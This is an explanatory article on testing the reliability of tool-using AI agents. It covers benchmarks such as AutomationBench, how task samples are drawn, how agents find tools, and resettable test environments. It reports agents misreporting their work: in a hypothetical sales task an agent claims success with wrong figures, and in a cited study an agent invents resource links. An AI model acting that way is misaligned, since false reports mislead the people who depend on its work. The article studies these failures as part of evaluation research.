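# Measuring the reliability of AI agents that use tools across thousands of services

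## What it means for a tool-using agent to be reliable

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools in a loop until it stops. A language model on its own only produces text, but with tools it can search a mailbox, correct a customer record, move a meeting or refund a payment. Companies now give agents office tasks that each span several applications. To test an agent, a tester gives it a job in a controlled setting, lets it act, and checks what it changed. One successful attempt shows that the agent can do the job. Reliability is a stricter standard that covers whether the agent does the job properly every time and how much harm it does when it fails.

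An agent's services are the outside applications it reads and changes, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Each service accepts requests from other programs through an application programming interface (API), at addresses called endpoints. A tool call is one request by the agent to a service, with a named action and its arguments, such as "update this deal, stage = Closed Won". Many services now describe their tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, but an agent can also call an API directly.

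### From request to end state

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. AutomationBench, a test that the automation company Zapier released in April 2026, illustrates how a run works. The test software first sets up a small simulated company with customer records, email threads and spreadsheets. The agent then gets a single message with a request and cannot ask questions. It has two tools: a keyword search over descriptions of about 500 endpoints, which returns the five best matches, and a tool that sends a request to the endpoint the model picks. The model receives the reply as text and uses it to choose its next call. This loop can repeat for at most 50 steps, each of which may include several parallel calls, but agents rarely reach the limit (Shepard and Salimans, *AutomationBench*, 2026).

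A finished run produces a trajectory (the full record of messages, tool calls and replies) and an end state (the data now in all the services). The two may not match. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight, when success depends only on whether the database holds a reservation. The grader, which may be code, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. AutomationBench uses code that checks only the end state.

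Testers use the word "harness" for two pieces of software, which causes confusion. The agent harness gives the model its instructions and tools and runs the agent loop. The evaluation harness sets up the tasks, runs the agent, records what happens and applies the grader. A score therefore applies to a model inside a particular agent harness, as Anthropic points out, and the same model may do better or worse in another.

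### The Meridian Corp deal

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* shows one sales task in full. The request is informal and hurried. The Meridian Corp Platform Deal has just closed, and the agent must mark it as won, send the win notice to the right team under the routing policy, confirm the account's tier from a spreadsheet, convert currencies if needed, and check for open support escalations (customer problems that support staff have flagged as urgent).

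Nearly every part of that request involves data that could mislead the agent. The customer database holds three Platform Deals with similar names: Meridian Corp at €120,000, Meridian Solutions at $150,000 and Meridian Corporation at $95,000. The exchange-rate sheet has two rows for euros to dollars, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate applies, so the Meridian Corp deal is worth 120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000. An agent that uses the older rate gets $132,000, which looks just as plausible. The tier sheet also has conflicting rows, with one from December that puts the account in the middle tier (Mid-Market) and a newer one from January that puts it in the top tier (Enterprise).

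The request also refers to a policy without giving its location, so the agent has to find it in an email. Under the policy, notices about Enterprise deals go to the executive team, those about Mid-Market deals to the vice-president of sales, and those about small-business deals to another address. If the account has an open escalation rated Critical or High, the support-escalation team must also be notified. There is such an escalation, but it is recorded on Meridian Corp's parent account, so an agent that checks only Meridian Corp's own account will miss it.

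A correct run ends with the right deal marked as won and a notice sent to each of two addresses, both giving the deal's name, its amount ($156,000) and its tier (Enterprise). No notice should go to the wrong sales teams. Six assertions, each a single check on the end state, test for this. Suppose an agent uses the older row in each sheet. It marks the right deal as won, tells the vice-president of sales that a $132,000 Mid-Market deal has closed, finds no case on the account and reports that everything is done. This could happen without any call returning an error. A manager who read only the final message would have no reason to doubt it, even though the amount, the tier and the recipient would all be wrong.

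### Capability and reliability

An agent that gets the Meridian deal right once has shown that it can do the task, but it may still fail tomorrow, because a model's output varies between runs even when the task stays the same. For this reason, Anthropic recommends separate capability and regression tests. The capability set holds tasks that the agent mostly fails, which leaves room to improve. The regression set holds tasks that it should pass nearly every time, so any drop in the score suggests that something has broken.

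An average can hide the difference completely. Suppose that two agents each pass 60% of their runs on a hundred tasks. The steady agent passes the same 60 tasks every time and fails the same 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, every time. A company can put the steady agent to work at once by keeping it away from the 40 tasks, while there is no task at all that it can leave to the erratic one. (Testers put a number on this with pass^k, the probability that all k runs at a task succeed.)

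Real agents are fairly erratic. On 24 November 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents using the leading models fail to complete about four in ten of these tasks on average. The testers ran every task three times under identical conditions. Even GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

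How an agent fails matters as well as how often. An agent that gives up on the Meridian task without changing anything scores zero, and so does one that marks the Meridian Solutions deal as won and announces it to the wrong team. Giving up takes a few minutes of the company's time, but a false win may remain in the sales figures until somebody closes the quarter.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is getting the same result on the same task, and robustness is continuing to work when conditions worsen or the wording changes. Predictability is an agent's ability to identify when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how frequent and severe the failures are. They tested 14 models from 18 months of releases, running each task five times with reworded instructions,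 and injected faults into the tools. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only modestly.

That finding depends on which part of reliability one looks at. By June 2026, Princeton's public dashboard of these measures included results for two generations of Google's small Gemini models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.8%, predictability from 0.60 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.82 to 0.97, but consistency rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. The newer model is therefore much better at several things that a buyer would call reliability, but hardly better at doing the same task the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues call their results tentative and say that the choice of measures is partly subjective. They also say that very high accuracy could make the distinction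 between reliability and accuracy moot, but that high-stakes work without supervision would require accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for this to happen.

### Thirty calls in a row

Long tasks make small error rates expensive. In the tests that Shepard and Salimans ran, Claude Opus 4.7 made 29.8 tool calls per task on average and GPT-5.4 made 43.9. Take a task of 30 calls, assume that every call must be right, and give each call a 99% chance of being right whatever happened before it. Then

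$$P(\text{all 30 right}) = 0.99^{30} \approx 0.74.$$

An agent that errs once in a hundred calls fails about one task in four. The same formula gives these success rates for other lengths and other levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy per call | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

To finish 99% of 30-call tasks, the agent could afford only about one wrong call in 3,000.

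This often-quoted calculation assumes, among other things, that errors are independent. If each of the 30 calls is wrong in 1% of runs, but no two errors ever fall in the same run, then 30% of runs contain an error and the success rate is 70%. If instead all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, say because the model misreads the request and gets every call wrong from there, then 99% of runs succeed. So even if we knew that accuracy per call was exactly 99%, the success rate could be anywhere between 70% and 99%. Agents' errors do tend to cluster, since an early mistake carries over into later calls. For example, an agent that has picked the wrong Meridian deal will go on to convert the wrong amount and look up the wrong account.

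The other big assumption is that no error can be undone. AutomationBench grades the end state, so an agent that updates a record five times instead of once still passes if the last version is right. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, the effective error rate would fall to 0.5% per call and the success rate would rise to 0.995³⁰, or about 86%. How much repair is possible depends on the action. An agent can reread a spreadsheet or move a deal back to its earlier stage, but it cannot unsend a win notice that the vice-president has already read.

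The formula also leaves out failures caused by calls the agent never makes. An agent can make 30 faultless calls and still fail because it never looked at Meridian Corp's parent account. The 74% is useful as a warning that tasks with more calls are harder to complete without error, but it doesn't reliably predict any actual score.

### A few dozen services out of thousands

The Meridian task needs a customer database, some spreadsheets and a mailbox, but agents could encounter far more services at work. Zapier, which connects services to one another, counted more than 9,000 integrations in April 2026, with more than 66,000 triggers and actions (Clifton, 2026, *Introducing AutomationBench*). A trigger is an event that starts a workflow, such as a new email, and an action is something the workflow then does. Companies had also built over 140,000 private integrations for their internal systems.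 By November, *Which AI models can you automate on Zapier?* (Replogle, 2026) put the number of apps at more than 10,000.

AutomationBench simulates 47 apps, about half of one percent of the April count but a lot by the field's standards. In Shepard and Salimans's comparison, AppWorld has 9 apps and the current version of τ-bench has 4 domains. ITSMBench, a test of IT support work from Atomicwork (2026) and a partner, has 42 mock systems. The comparison also includes bigger collections, such as ToolBench with over 16,000 APIs and Mind2Web with 137 websites, but neither grades the end state. Benchmarks have so far gained breadth by giving up a proper check on the result, probably because a simulated service that correctly records everything an agent writes to it takes a lot of work to build.

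Combinations of services widen the gap between what a test covers and what an agent might encounter. Cross-service tasks go wrong where data passes from one application to another, and 47 services make 1,081 pairs, while 9,000 make about 40 million. Most of those pairs never come up in anyone's work, but a test of this size still covers only a small sample of what an agent might encounter, so the usefulness of its score depends heavily on how well the testers chose that sample.

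### Where the scores stand

In April 2026 the best overall score on AutomationBench was 9.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.6% and GPT-5.4 at 7.6%. On 23 November 2026 the top entry on Zapier's leaderboard scored 56.32% and cost $1.69 per task. The best scores by business domain ranged from 43.33% in human resources, up from 39.17% nine days earlier, to 68% in marketing and in operations. Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief* gives spring scores for three domains. Between 21 April and 23 November, the best score rose from 18.0% to 68% in marketing, from 8.3% to 65% in finance, and from 10.0% to 46% in support.

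Some of that rise could come from changes to the test. The November leaderboard is labeled version 1.0.6, and Shepard and Salimans had said in April that they would keep fixing bugs and give major changes a new version. Fixing an impossible task raises scores without any agent getting better. But such fixes are unlikely to explain most of the 46-point rise. When Shepard and Salimans gave the models hints about which endpoints to call, even small models passed roughly 80% to 100% of tasks, so few tasks can have been impossible originally. Training on similar tasks is a likelier contributor. Zapier publishes 600 of the tasks and suggests using them for training, and the private tasks used for the leaderboard started from a similar mix.

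Zapier also has a commercial interest here, since it sells automation and Replogle's guide uses the leaderboard to steer customers towards models they can run on its platform. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, has run the private tasks in partnership with Zapier. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) put the best score at 48.6% in July, and by 29 November the best score in its *AutomationBench-AA* was 79.3%. These scores are not comparable with Zapier's, because they measure the share of objectives completed without breaking a business rule and can give partial credit for an unfinished task, whereas Zapier counts only tasks that are correct in every scored detail. They confirm a steep rise under a different operator, but they don't show that the tasks resemble real work, because the tasks are still Zapier's.

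All of these scores come from one run per task. Shepard and Salimans report that the total typically varies by no more than about 1% between runs, but it can stay that steady even if different tasks pass and fail each time. The best agent completed 56% of the tasks on a single try, but that score doesn't show how many of them it would complete again.

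## Choosing which services and tasks to test

A team can't test an agent on every combination of services, so it has to choose a sample of tasks. Zapier's 9,000 services form about 40 million pairs and 121 billion groups of three. Running one task for each pair would cost about $68 million at the leading AutomationBench entry's $1.69 per task, and someone would have to write all those tasks first. How the team chooses its sample determines what the score can be used for.

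### Drawing the sample

Testers start with a list of the services the agent could encounter and the actions each one offers. A company can build this list from its own connected accounts and usage logs. Covering the whole market is harder. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), for example, collected 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces.

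Hand-picked lists tend to favor services that work well. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the tools on a hand-picked list lacked optional safety annotations, against 58.8% in a random draw. Raw lists can also be full of duplicates. Afsar found that 68.8% and 85.6% of the rows in two collections used for benchmarks were exact repeats, so a team should remove duplicates before counting anything.

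The team then weights the actions by how often people use them, which it can count from the logs, and by how much harm an error could do, which it has to judge. Reading a calendar is harmless, recording the wrong stage for a sales deal is a nuisance, and a payment to the wrong supplier may be impossible to recover.

Suppose the team has the resources to build 120 tasks. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that each task takes 4 to 6 hours to build and about 5 more for each round of checking. At that rate, 120 tasks with one round of checks take about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person. Running every task five times at $1.69 per run costs about $1,000, which is much less than the labor.

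The team picks 60 services. Forty are the ones its users rely on most, and the other 20 are drawn at random from the remaining 8,960, with busier services more likely to be drawn. The team sorts the agent's jobs into four groups. The shares and results here are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones.

| Group | Share of jobs | Tasks if drawn by use alone | Tasks drawn | Passed |
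|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common services, reading and reversible changes | 70% | 84 | 50 | 40 |
| Common services, changes that are hard to undo | 12% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| Rarer services, reading and reversible changes | 15% | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Rarer services, changes that are hard to undo | 3% | 4 | 20 | 6 |

The agent passes 76 of 120 tasks, or 63%, but that figure doesn't describe anybody's workload, because the team deliberately drew too many dangerous tasks. To estimate the success rate on ordinary work, it weights each group's pass rate by the group's share of jobs:

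$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.12 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.03 \times 0.30 \approx 0.73.$$

The extra dangerous tasks are still worth having. Failures on changes that are hard to undo make up only 6.9% of all jobs, while the milder failures make up 20%. If the team reckons that a failure of the dangerous kind costs 20 times as much, those 6.9% account for 87% of the expected damage. A sample drawn by use alone would have had 18 tasks with which to measure them, instead of 55. (Even 6 passes out of 20 is a rough measurement, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%.)

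Tasks also differ in what makes them hard. Some services return long lists one page at a time, some refuse access to certain records, and some hold several records with nearly the same name. Splitting each of the four groups by all three features would give 32 cells with fewer than four tasks in each. Setting quotas is more practical, for example at least 30 tasks with paging, spread over all four groups.

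The 60 services still make 1,770 pairs. A task that uses four services contains six pairs, so 120 tasks can cover at most 720 pairs, and the logs are the best guide to which pairs to test. Similarly, *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a test of customer-service agents, combines 11 domains, such as flights and hotels, into 14 multi-domain settings, although 550 combinations of two to four domains were possible.

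Tasks generated from the same template tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used 119 tasks from only 21 templates to test ways of giving agents access to tools. When Rai redid the statistics with the template as the unit of analysis, two of the six significant results were no longer significant.

### How existing benchmarks cover the ground

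| Benchmark | Services and tools | Tasks | How the agent gets its tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | More than 16,000 APIs | 500 test requests | By search |
| Toolathlon | 32 applications, 604 tools | 108 | The tester loads the services that the task needs |
| AutomationBench | 47 simulated applications, about 500 endpoints | More than 1,200 | By search, five results at a time |

ToolBench (Qin et al., 2024) takes its APIs from RapidAPI, a public marketplace. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana et al., 2026) counts 46,984 distinct endpoints in ToolBench. Some are unlike anything a company would use. The correct answer to one test request is an API called "Testing out Sharing w/ Rachael", and another answer involves "Fake Brightcove". The answer key lists the APIs that a reference solution called, so a tester can check whether an agent found them but has no customer record to inspect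 afterwards. ToolBench is still useful for studying search, but it is of little use for measuring whether an agent can finish a job.

Toolathlon uses real software, including Google Calendar, Notion and the data warehouse Snowflake, and checks each task's result with a separate script. Li and colleagues began with more than 50 applications and wrote tasks freely, then wrote more for important applications that had too few. This second round is easy to copy. The selection still reflects its makers, who were computer science researchers and students. It includes two services for arXiv papers and one for tracking machine-learning experiments. The agent's tools can only read data in 14 of the 32 services. Toolathlon also does not test tool discovery, because each task comes with fewer than ten services already loaded, and the agent sees about 70 tools on average.

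AutomationBench keeps both the search and the check on the end state, but its services are simulated and its tasks don't represent ordinary work. Zapier chose the six business domains from the most common uses among its 3.7 million client companies, according to Clifton, but each domain has 100 public tasks regardless of how common its work is. Within the domains, Shepard and Salimans looked for workflows that are difficult to set up, starting from customers' complaints about Zapier's own agent product, and then made the easy ones harder. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the benchmark and 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. A company whose work is mostly simple would see a success rate much closer to 97%.

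IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* describes another compromise, a test with more than 8,000 APIs across 62 domains, backed by real databases. This is very broad for a test with checkable results, but its reasoning chains have only three to seven steps, whereas agents on AutomationBench make 30 or 40 calls per task.

### Finding the right tool

An agent with a handful of tools can read all their descriptions before it starts. According to Anthropic's documentation for tool search, 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), and models choose less accurately once 30 to 50 tools are loaded. At the same rate, Zapier's 66,000 triggers and actions would take up 13 to 26 million tokens before the agent started its task. The agent therefore has to search for tools, so a test with thousands of services partly measures how well it searches.

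AutomationBench's keyword search uses BM25, a standard method that scores each description by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for the description's length. BM25 doesn't compare meanings, so a search for "notify the team" would not match an endpoint described as "posts a message to a channel". *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a live catalog of 2,000 tools in which a keyword search for the messaging service Slack found nothing, because no description contained the word. A method that also compared meanings returned Microsoft Teams, which the company uses for messages. The evaluation counts this as a success, which is reasonable for that company, but in a company that has both services, the same result could lead an agent to send the message to the wrong place.

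Agents are also bad at searching for tools. In one task from *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), the agent had to find a fact about the number 42, some learning resources on diversity, and an example of how to use the word "excellent". It searched for all three with one broad query, found a dictionary tool but nothing for the other two parts, and stopped. It then answered from memory and invented plausible links to learning resources.

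To measure discovery, a tester lists the tools each task needs, logs every search, and calculates recall, the share of needed tools that appeared in the results. The tester can then see where losses occur by calculating the same share for the tools the agent called and the calls it got right. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, GPT-5.5 found 75.2% of the needed tools, called 68.0%, and made 66.0% of the needed calls correctly. It therefore lost about 25 percentage points in the search and only nine afterwards. The test was lenient about those later mistakes, though, because a wrong call produced a failure message and the agent could try again, whereas in a real customer database the call might have gone through.

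Small miss rates compound across tools, as they do over a chain of calls. If an agent finds each of six needed tools 95% of the time, independently, it finds all six in about 74% of runs (0.95⁶). Recall also depends on how many results each search returns. The ToolBench requests that need several tools from one category have 6.5 correct endpoints on average, so a single search that returns five candidates cannot find every correct endpoint for a typical request. Zhang and colleagues measured recall of 14.3% on these requests with five candidates and 22.9% with twenty. However, they searched once per request, while an agent on AutomationBench can search again with different words.

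The answer key should accept any tool that would do the job. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that the strongest models found 87–88% of expected tools in a registry of 511, but the expected tools came from one reference solution, so an agent that took another valid route would lose points. *SING* (2026) avoids this by treating an equivalent tool as found. Its failure categories, with a check of the catalog added in front, give a practical way to sort failed runs:

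1. If no tool in the catalog can do the job, the task is broken, and the run doesn't count against the agent.
2. If a suitable tool exists but the agent never searched for what it does, the agent planned badly.
3. If the agent asked for the right thing and no suitable tool came back, the search failed.
4. If a suitable tool came back and the agent ignored it or used it wrongly, the mistake came after the search.

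Rerunning the tasks with the correct tools supplied is a good cross-check. Rai did this for three models in a mock company with 42 tools. With a small router model choosing the tools, Gemma passed 93.3% of tasks and Nemotron 67.2%. With the correct list, Gemma passed every task but Nemotron passed only 68.1%, so better tool selection would barely help Nemotron. Rai cautions that the correct list also reveals part of the plan, so the pass rates with it are upper limits on what better tool selection could achieve.

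### More tools to choose from

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, expanded the catalog of an office assistant already in use from 51 to 584 tools and asked models to pick the right ones for each request. They scored the picks with F1, which falls if the model misses valid tools or adds invalid ones. When the request didn't name the tool, GPT-5.4's score fell from 58.2% to 42.1% as the catalog grew. When the request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", the models stayed above 90% at every catalog size. Naming the application in every test task therefore removes most of the difficulty of finding the right tool.

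Gillespie and Perry then gave the model a shortlist of 20 tools that always included the valid ones. The score still fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the catalog grew. Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because the average number of valid tools per request doubled and a model that picked only one of them lost points. But the model also picked more invalid tools when it chose from the full catalog, which suggests that it confused products such as Gmail and Outlook.

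With 584 tools, shortlisting by similarity of meaning raised the score from 42.1% to 52.5%, while shortlisting by keywords lowered it to 32.8%. Office tools share too much vocabulary for keywords to separate them. AutomationBench's keyword search may not lower scores as much, because its agents can look at the results and search again.

In most other tests, agents also did worse as the number of tools grew, but the size of the drop varied. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every method did worse as a library grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tools, though the test used a very small model. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight decline as the number of candidate tools rose. In *GatewayBench* (2026), success stayed nearly flat when the number of irrelevant tools went from 158 to 358, but in one of its setups the agent could find tools only through search, so it never saw the extra ones. All of these results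 come from models at least a generation old, and newer models may do better. The total number of tools probably matters less than how many of them resemble the right one.

A test with 60 services will therefore make searching look easier than it would be among 9,000. A team can partly correct for this with little work by adding descriptions of other services to the search index without simulating those services. Rai added up to 1,958 real tools from a public catalog as distractors. A team could do the same with the services it left out, and have any call to them return a message that the service is not connected. It should first remove any service that could do the task.

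### Writing tasks and checking them

Shepard and Salimans based their tasks on the structure of workflows that customers had complained about, without copying the customers' data. They grouped similar workflows and had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 write tasks from them, followed by many more passes for realism and difficulty. Every task requires the agent to change at least one record. If a task calls for judgment, the agent has to record its decision by changing a status or a score, so that code can check it.

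One of their tasks shows how decoys work. The user asks the agent to add a fire drill to a project, using the latest unread email from the facilities team. The inbox holds six candidate emails and 30 unrelated messages. Five of the candidates are decoys. One has already been read, one is about a safety audit, and one is from the maintenance team. The other two are newer than the right email but are marked "DRAFT" and "SUPERSEDED", and a policy in a spreadsheet forbids acting on either. Four of the decoys each have a negative assertion, which fails if the agent creates the task described in that decoy. A failed assertion shows which mistake the agent made, so these decoys are more useful than unrelated messages.

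A task that no model passes may be hard or impossible. To find out which, Shepard and Salimans wrote hints that let small models pass roughly 80% to 100% of tasks. The hints name endpoints and give clues about the arguments, but not their values, since a model that had the values could skip the lookups. Suppose a small model passes 540 of 600 tasks with these hints. Those 540 are solvable, and their graders accept at least one solution. The other 60 may be broken or just hard, so a person has to check them.

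The hints point to the endpoints that the task's author had in mind, so a pass with hints doesn't show that an agent could have found those endpoints by searching, or that a sensible colleague would read the request the same way. The reference solver Rai used, a program that completes each task without a language model, has a similar limitation. People have to judge whether a request is clear, as five or six experienced authors did for Toolathlon.

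Zapier keeps the AutomationBench tasks behind its leaderboard private, which stops developers from training on the exact questions. But the private tasks also had extra hardening, so an agent's lower score on them could come from either memorization of the public set or the harder questions. A team that wants to detect memorization should finish all its tasks before dividing them at random into public and private sets. Variants of one template should stay in the same set, or the private tasks will be close copies of the public ones.

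### Tasks tuned against today's models

Model-written tasks tend to be neater than real requests. Gillespie and Perry compared requests written by GPT-4o with 1,435 from real users. The real requests contained misspellings, fragments and unclear aims, and scores on them were 10 to 15 points lower. Some AutomationBench tasks are also too neat. In the fire-drill task, the user supplies the internal codes for the workspace and the project, which few people would know by heart.

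Making tasks harder until current models fail can also understate how reliable those models are, because some failures are due to chance. Suppose a team writes 1,000 tasks, runs a model once on each, and keeps the 500 it fails. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each task, it will pass about 250 of those 500 on the next run, so its score will rise from zero to about 50% without any change in the model. Running each task several times before deciding whether to keep it reduces this effect.

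The choice of tasks can also determine which model scores highest. In April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level on AutomationBench at just under 10%, but they passed largely different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks Opus passed, and Opus failed 70% of the tasks Gemini passed. Removing every task that Opus passed would have left Opus with a score of zero and Gemini with between 7% and 8%. Removing the tasks Gemini passed instead would have put Opus ahead. Shepard and Salimans did not remove tasks this way, but they developed their decoys by finding out what current models struggle with, and they acknowledge that generated data carries some risk of favoring one model over another.

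The best protection is probably to set aside some tasks that people wrote from real requests and nobody made harder. If a new agent gains 20 points on the tasks that were made harder but none on these, it has most likely got better at spotting decoys.

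## Building an environment that can be reset and repeated

Two runs of the same task are comparable only if both start from the same data. Suppose the first agent marks the Meridian deal as won in a real customer database and nobody changes it back. The second agent finds the deal already at the right stage, so it satisfies the assertion about the stage without doing anything. To run the task five times, a tester needs an environment that returns to the same starting point before each run. The environment includes the services, their data, the clock and whatever else the agent can reach over the network.

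A tester can supply the services in four ways: connect the agent to live accounts, replay replies recorded from the real services, write a simulation in code with its own database, or have a language model make up the replies.

| Method | Cost of adding a service | Faithfulness | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live accounts | A test account, then a cleanup after every run | Exact on the day of the test | Data change between runs, and mistakes have real effects |
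| Recorded replies | A successful live session for each task | Exact for the recorded calls | A sensible call that nobody recorded gets an error |
| Coded simulation | Labor for every endpoint | Good for the behavior that somebody coded | Rules and side effects are missing |
| Model-made replies | A description of the interface, then a model call for every tool call | Plausible but unchecked | Records are invented or contradict each other |

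### Live accounts

On a live service, the agent encounters real permissions, limits and error messages, and the tester doesn't have to build a test environment. But someone has to undo the agent's changes after every run, and some, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Live data also change when no agent is running. For *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had an agent pursue realistic goals on 121 live MCP servers and recorded the successful runs. They later repeated the calls from 246 of those runs, without a model, and compared the replies. Of the 938 calls that completed, 67% returned a reply that was not identical to the original. Only 0.4% failed because an interface had changed or data had vanished, so a tester who watched only for errors would have missed nearly all of the changes.

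The 33% share of identical replies depends heavily on the mix of services. Legal databases received 46% of the calls, and without them the share would be about 38%. The share was 90% for developer tools and 19% for science and health. A changed reply doesn't always change the right answer, but an agent tested on Monday and another on Friday could still face different tasks, and the difference would be larger for some subjects than for others. Another 320 calls failed for reasons that Kamiński and colleagues could not identify. If all of these faults were permanent, 26% of the calls would count as broken.

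### Recorded replies

Kamiński and colleagues replay their recordings to score agents. When an agent makes a call, the evaluation harness looks for a recorded call with sufficiently similar arguments and returns the recorded reply, so every model gets the same data. They tested 24 models this way on 750 tasks. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks in all three attempts.

A recording covers only the route the first agent took. If a later agent makes a reasonable call that wasn't recorded, it gets an error, and a run that takes an entirely new route fails. Human reviewers of one model's results would have passed 230 of the 461 that the grader had failed, and rejected only 26 of the 514 it had passed. Missing recordings don't explain all 230, since the grader may also have lacked some acceptable tools. Scores from replayed services are best read as lower limits.

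Looser matching allows more routes but can return the wrong record. Kamiński and colleagues compare calls field by field, fall back on a text-similarity function from Python's standard library, and accept scores of 0.75 or higher. That function scores "Meridian Corp" and "Meridian Corporation" at 0.79. A harness that compared only those two names could return the €120,000 deal to an agent that had asked for the $95,000 one, with no error message. It is safer to require exact matches for names and record numbers and allow loose ones only for free text, such as search queries.

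Simple recordings also don't reflect changes the agent makes. If the agent reads a deal's stage, updates it and reads it again, the second read returns the old stage. The agent may then treat the update as failed and repeat it. Recordings therefore work best for services the agent only reads, such as a source of exchange rates.

### Coded simulations

A coded simulation keeps a small database for each service and updates it whenever the agent writes something. AutomationBench stores the data in Pydantic models, which are Python classes that check the type of every field. Shepard and Salimans reproduced the structure of the real interfaces, including paging, required fields and common error codes. They left out authentication, so the agent never encounters an expired login, and they warn that their applications don't match production behavior exactly.

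In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) simulated fewer services than AutomationBench, but in more depth. They built replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project manager Linear from public interface descriptions. Their tasks cover 108 endpoints, an average of 27 per service, compared with about 11 per application in AutomationBench. They argue that because an agent sees only requests and replies, a replica only has to reply correctly to the requests the tasks involve.

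This argument works well for tasks within one service, like those Pysklo and colleagues built, but less well for tasks that span several. The group treats notifications as irrelevant to the evaluation, but a real calendar can email an invitation to every guest, and the agent may later read that email in another service. A team that connected the group's calendar replica to a simulated mailbox would have to add the invitation emails.

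*MCPAgentBench* simplifies its simulations further. It collects definitions of more than 20,000 tools from 9,714 MCP servers and rebuilds 141 of the tools as local servers with one tool each. GPT-4o wrote a stub for each tool, a short function that accepts the tool's arguments and returns a reply, and experts reviewed and corrected the code. The grader compares the agent's calls with a single accepted solution, so the stubs don't need a shared database. But the results don't show whether a series of calls would have produced the correct final data.

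The main drawback of a coded simulation is the labor it takes. Simulating 9,000 services with 11 endpoints each means coding about 99,000 endpoints. If each endpoint took one hour to write and check, one person working full time would need nearly 50 years.

### Replies made up by a language model

A language model can imitate a service from its description alone, so adding a service takes almost no work at first. This method developed from attempts to stabilize ToolBench, which relied on live APIs. *StableToolBench* (2024) put a virtual server between the agent and those APIs. The server first checks a cache for the same tool and arguments. If it finds no entry, it calls the real API. If the API is unavailable, a language model writes the reply. The server saves each new reply, so the same call gets the same reply next time.

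Saving an invented reply makes it consistent but not correct. The first agent to make a new call also determines the reply that every later agent gets for the same call. A tester who uses this design should label each cached reply as real or invented and freeze the cache before comparing agents.

Later projects trained models specifically to imitate services. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) covers more than 7,000 APIs. The simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026) draws on 50,011 tool interfaces and 241,949 real requests with their replies. That averages fewer than five examples per interface, which is probably too few to show how a service handles duplicates, permissions and unusual arguments.

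A simulated service typically fails when an agent looks up a record that doesn't exist. One prompt in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) instructs the simulator to reuse results from a reference conversation if there are any, and otherwise to generate "reasonable results". Suppose an agent searches for "Meridain" by mistake. A real database would probably return nothing, and a careful agent would check the spelling. The simulator may instead invent a Meridain account with a tier and an owner, and the agent will continue as if the customer were real.

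Combining the model with ordinary code prevents some of these errors. *Gecko* (2026) checks the arguments before generating a reply and tracks how the task's data change. *ParaAgent* first uses fixed rules to check, for example, that the tool exists and the call has every required argument. A team can also measure the simulator's error rate. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gives the simulator a starting state and a call, then compares the state and reply it predicts with those from a coded environment.

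Using a model to simulate tool replies also adds randomness. If an agent passes three runs out of five, the tester can't easily tell whether the agent or the simulator behaved differently. The simulator also costs money each time it replies, and 600 runs with 30 tool calls each need up to 18,000 extra model calls.

For the 60-service test in the previous section, a team could write simulated versions of the services the agent changes and record responses from those it only reads. It could use replies generated by a model to try out ideas for tasks, and run a few finished tasks on live test accounts as a check.

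### One run from start to finish

The Meridian task shows what the evaluation harness must do in each run. Several details below come from Agent-Diff, whose replicas store their data in PostgreSQL, a standard database system.

1. The harness creates an isolated copy. In Agent-Diff, each run gets its own schema, a separate set of tables within the database. Every request carries the run's identifier and reaches only that run's tables.

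2. It loads the starting data from a fixed template. These include the three deals with similar names, both exchange rates, the tier sheet and the emails. The harness then calculates a checksum (a short code that changes if the data change) and stops if it differs from the checksum of earlier runs.

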